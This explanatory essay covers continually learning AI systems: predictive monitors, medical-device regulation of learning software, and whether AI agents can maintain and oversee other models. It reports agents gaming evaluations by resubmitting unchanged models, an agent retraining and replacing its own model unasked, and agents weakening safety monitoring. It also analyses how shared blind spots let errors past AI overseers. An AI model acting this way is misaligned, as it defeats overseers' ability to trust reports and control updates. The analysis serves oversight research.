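Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the learning process as well as the models it produces. Before release, evaluators would run many copies of a system through long simulated deployments. Some copies would receive scripted requests, some would work with simulated users who react to their answers, and some would decide for themselves what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and measure each copy's abilities and behaviour.

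The results would show which kinds of behaviour the system tends to develop. They would also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a program that uses the system's current state and likely future experience to forecast how it will change. A release test can detect a bad change only after the model has learned it, while an accurate monitor could pause learning before that happens.

Even a large set of simulations would leave some risk. If 300 simulated deployments all went well, the evaluators could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of deployments would go badly. Out of ten thousand customer teams, about 100 could still end up with bad assistants, even if the simulated users behaved exactly like real ones.

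Pacchiardi and colleagues also identify two deeper obstacles. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as in weather systems. If two assistants start 0.01 points apart on some measure of behaviour and the gap doubles every week, they will be about 10 points apart after ten weeks. Measuring the starting point twice as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only one week.

The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and its early experience may determine which one it settles into. Every simulation could lead to a good pattern even if a rare sequence of requests would lead to a bad one. Users might then reinforce the bad pattern by rewarding it. Two runs that start almost identically and then diverge can reveal chaos, and a single run can reveal an additional pattern, but no number of good runs can rule out either.

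Developers may be able to design systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make similar models converge over time, limits on how much a system can learn before forecasts become unreliable, and automatic pauses or rollbacks when a monitor's confidence drops. Their paper reports no experiments. They recommend starting with existing systems that learn from context or stored notes, since these already change with experience.

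### What medical regulators allow

Medical devices are a useful test case because regulators have had to decide in advance which software changes a manufacturer may make without asking again. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, and issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

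The plans can include changes that software makes by itself, also known as "continuous learning", as well as changes that need human review, according to JD Supra's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Healthcare Dive reports that the manufacturer must state which kind it intends and whether every device will receive the same update or updates may differ by hospital or patient. The planned changes must also be specific enough to test.

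Continuous learning still seems to be rare or absent in practice. More than 1,500 AI devices had received FDA clearance or authorisation by June 2026, but Afdideh and colleagues wrote in October that marketed devices are "generally locked". That wording allows for exceptions, but there appears to be no public record of an authorised device that continually changes its own weights in use.

The FDA's system for reporting problems is also poorly suited to detecting gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A device that slowly loses accuracy may never cause a reportable event, because no single wrong answer stands out. A rollback rule that relied on these reports could therefore miss bio-creep completely.

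The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper asking for advice on testing such devices before release and monitoring them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting recommendations, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Under Article 15, developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Under Article 43(4), a change to such a system doesn't require a new conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) if the developer planned and documented the change at the first assessment.

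The second provision resembles an FDA plan, but Afdideh and colleagues found that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent procedure. It remains unclear which unplanned changes are substantial enough to require reassessment. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate device regulation. An ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk rules.

China's medical regulator is stricter and, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, doesn't allow devices to learn while in use. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data without a new submission if its performance doesn't differ significantly from that of the last registered version. Because that version is the reference, a series of small updates can't move the standard in the way that causes bio-creep.

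All these approaches work best when a developer can say in advance what will change. The maker of a sepsis predictor can plan to retrain it on each hospital's records and require each retrained version to reach a certain sensitivity, but the maker of a general assistant can't list everything its users will teach it over the next year. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, notes that some current laws determine which general models to regulate partly by the computing power used to train them, and that this measure becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use.

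Learning after release also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally against clients. The original developer had prevented this, and another company had adapted the model for insurers. The agent did not intend the change and probably could not have detected it.

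## Could AI agents do the upkeep instead of people?

A learning system that needs constant upkeep could still run without people if other AI systems did the work. Agents can already do a useful part of it, especially when a score shows whether they have succeeded. They are much less reliable at deciding what the score should measure or which plan is worth trying, and a system that runs for months would need those decisions too.

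Agents could be much cheaper than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of running a research agent at roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. If a company had ten thousand customer teams with separate weights, and each team's daily update needed 15 minutes of attention, the work would take 2,500 hours a day. That would cost $375,000 at the human rate and $10,000 at the agents' rate.

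### Monitoring and repairs

OpenAI has measured how often its own coding agents succeed at work of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared in November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Task | Period | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August–18 October | 79% |
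| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August–18 October | 25% |
| Research tasks that would take a person two to four hours | October | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | October | 35%, up from 13% in March |

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of OpenAI's method, which the company updated for the November comparison. For each task that researchers had given an agent, an AI classifier looked for evidence of the outcome and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and sorted the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have taken.

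The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't necessarily mean the agents became twice as good, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of the tasks that suit them and 20% of the others. If the suitable tasks grew from 5% to 43% of the total, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

The 79% for watching training runs is the most encouraging figure for upkeep, since every run has to be watched. But a single success rate doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms, and missed faults would harm an unattended system much more. The 25% for serving code matters less than it seems to, because engineers can write most of that code before an unattended run begins, although an agent might still have to repair it later.

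Agents also seem to be good at finding faults in the surrounding software. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research systems, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers after attendance fell. But in the six months before the September report, people still stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

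### Choosing the data and settings

Chen and colleagues gave agents a job closer to repairing a model that has drifted. They chose ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, and asked agents to train each one out of a small open model. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the training program, and chose the data and settings. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

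The score combined three to five safety tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers took the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so a large gain on another test couldn't make up for it, as it could with an ordinary average. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

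For each failure, the agents' best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method scored higher than the researchers' methods on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

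That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test an idea and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead will be luck. The result is still strong evidence that agents can choose data and settings well when they have a trustworthy score and can experiment quickly.

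An agent may be able to repair a model slightly stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. The repaired checkpoint scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet had been optimising for that audit, so the checkpoint's true score is probably a little lower.

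The problem would be harder with a deployed assistant. People chose or built the tests, and an agent can't work on a failure that has no test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the repairs lasted through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model that keeps learning would undergo.

The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. This would be dangerous in an agent that prepares updates for a release test. A bad update with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 64% chance of passing at least once if the agent submits it 20 times.

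### Defining the reward and approving the result

Other upkeep jobs have no score for an agent to improve. When Composer began asking programmers too many questions and making fewer edits, an agent might well have noticed the drop in edits. But someone then had to decide how many questions were too many and change the reward.

No benchmark directly measures how well agents make such decisions. The closest evidence comes from research planning, where a judge also has to choose before seeing the outcome. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety experiments, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of these pairs, compared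 with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

Random guessing would score 50% on average and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time. Since Baig and colleagues tested many models, the best score may be partly luck. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure also needs some caution because researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. *TASTE* therefore covers the cases on which experts can be brought to agree. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The benchmark shows that models don't match experts' clearest preferences, but it doesn't show that they make bad decisions.

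In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people went on to publish, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed the papers most in how likely the experts thought they were to succeed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also criticised agents' research judgement in interviews, but credited the company's coding agent with helping to generate important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

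We have even less evidence on whether agents can approve updates, undo them and decide when to stop, because companies mostly leave those decisions to people. An agent can easily restore an old checkpoint, but it is harder to tell whether a falling score calls for that or for a little retraining. According to OpenAI's September report, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. If a company always leaves that decision to an engineer, it can't learn whether Claude would have made the right choice alone.

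### From one task to a month of work

A success rate per task doesn't show how long a system can run without trouble. Suppose an agent checks every training run for a model that updates every five hours. That makes about 146 checks a month, and at a 79% success rate the agent fails about 31 of them. The number that matters is

harmful failures per month = checks × (1 − success rate) × share of failures that do lasting harm

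If 5% of failures do lasting harm, an agent that fails 21% of its 146 monthly checks would do lasting harm about 1.5 times a month (146 × 0.21 × 0.05). A full year without an intervention would suggest a rate of at most about one intervention every four months. To reduce harmful failures to that rate, the agent would need to succeed at 96.6% of its checks, or at 99.8% if every failure did harm.

Repeated checks could make the agent much safer than this if the checks fail independently of each other. The chance of missing a fault that stays visible for three runs would then be 0.21³, or 0.9%. But an agent that misses a fault because it doesn't recognise it as a fault will miss it again on every later run, so repeating the check leaves the chance at 21%.

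### When the overseer shares the learner's mistakes

The same difficulty arises when a second AI system checks the first. Suppose the coding assistant and its overseer are copies of one model, trained before the team replaced `log_event` with `audit_write`. If the assistant suggests `log_event`, the overseer approves because it has the same outdated knowledge. Two different models could also make this mistake if both had learned from the same old code.

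A small calculation shows why adding overseers may not help. Let s be the share of the learner's errors that come from a blind spot common to all the models. Let m be the chance that one overseer misses any other error, and k the number of overseers. If their remaining mistakes are independent, the chance that an error gets past all of them is

s + (1 − s) × m^k

Suppose 30% of errors fall in a blind spot that all the overseers share (s), and each overseer independently misses 10% of the other errors (m). One overseer misses 37% of all errors, and three together still miss just over 30%. If the developers tested the overseers only on errors outside the blind spot, they would find that three together miss one in a thousand and conclude that the system was very safe. Majority voting would also miss the errors in the blind spot.

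In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, approved their code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating. The 39 cases are a minimum, because the count would miss any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent with a stronger drive for reward might manipulate the evaluation itself.

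Developers can reduce the overlap by using a different model as the overseer, as Keeta did when it kept the diagnosis of failures outside CARE-31B. Checks that don't depend on any model's judgement help more. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, which would have protected the data even if the monitor had missed an attempt to read it. Running the assistant's code against the current logging system would similarly expose `log_event`, regardless of how the models judged it.

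### Would it count as unattended?

One answer is yes, because people would no longer do any of the upkeep. A release test and a rollback program are already parts of the learning system, and an upkeep agent is a more capable part of the same kind. A company that wants ten thousand separately trained assistants needs them to stay good without staff, and it matters little to the company which component keeps them that way.

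The other answer is that an overseeing agent only moves the problem. The learner still forgets and exploits its reward, so nobody has found a stable way for a model to learn. The overseer also depends on people. If it is frozen, it will go out of date, and its developer will eventually replace it with a version that people have trained, tested and approved. If it learns in use, it can drift too, so it needs upkeep of its own.

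The first answer seems right as long as the assistant and its overseer are assessed as one system. Together they could count as unattended if nobody maintained either of them during the run. The intervention log would then have to include every new version of the overseer and every change to its instructions. If the assistant needed no repairs for a year but engineers upgraded its overseer four times, that would count as four interventions.

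No system of this kind appears to exist yet. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it cannot. Anthropic's measurements of its own research and development are consistent with this. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of that work, meaning it did most of a task from a broad request while people supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude itself rated how much of the work it had done, so a shared blind spot could affect these figures too.

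### Who watches the overseer?

An upkeep agent needs permission to change weights, tests and releases, so its mistakes can be serious. In controlled experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on without being told to train anything. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal agents had weakened safety monitoring they had not been told to touch.

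Another agent could watch the overseer, but it would need a watcher too, and the models might all miss the same errors. The chain has to end with something other than an agent, such as a fixed rule, a result in the outside world or a person. Fixed rules can block certain actions, such as the overseer editing the log of its own decisions. But rules can't cover every bad decision, and a subtle security flaw may take months to cause a visible problem.

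At Anthropic, people still do the last step of checking agents' work. 凤凰网 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of that work each week for further examination, and that the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. If 1% of the flagged records contained a serious problem, the reviewers would see at most 50 or so of those 1,000 records. They therefore depend almost entirely on the automatic system to rank the records well. Reading 50 records at 15 minutes each takes about 12 hours a week, which is very little work for a company of Anthropic's size, but a learning system that relied on this review would still be attended.
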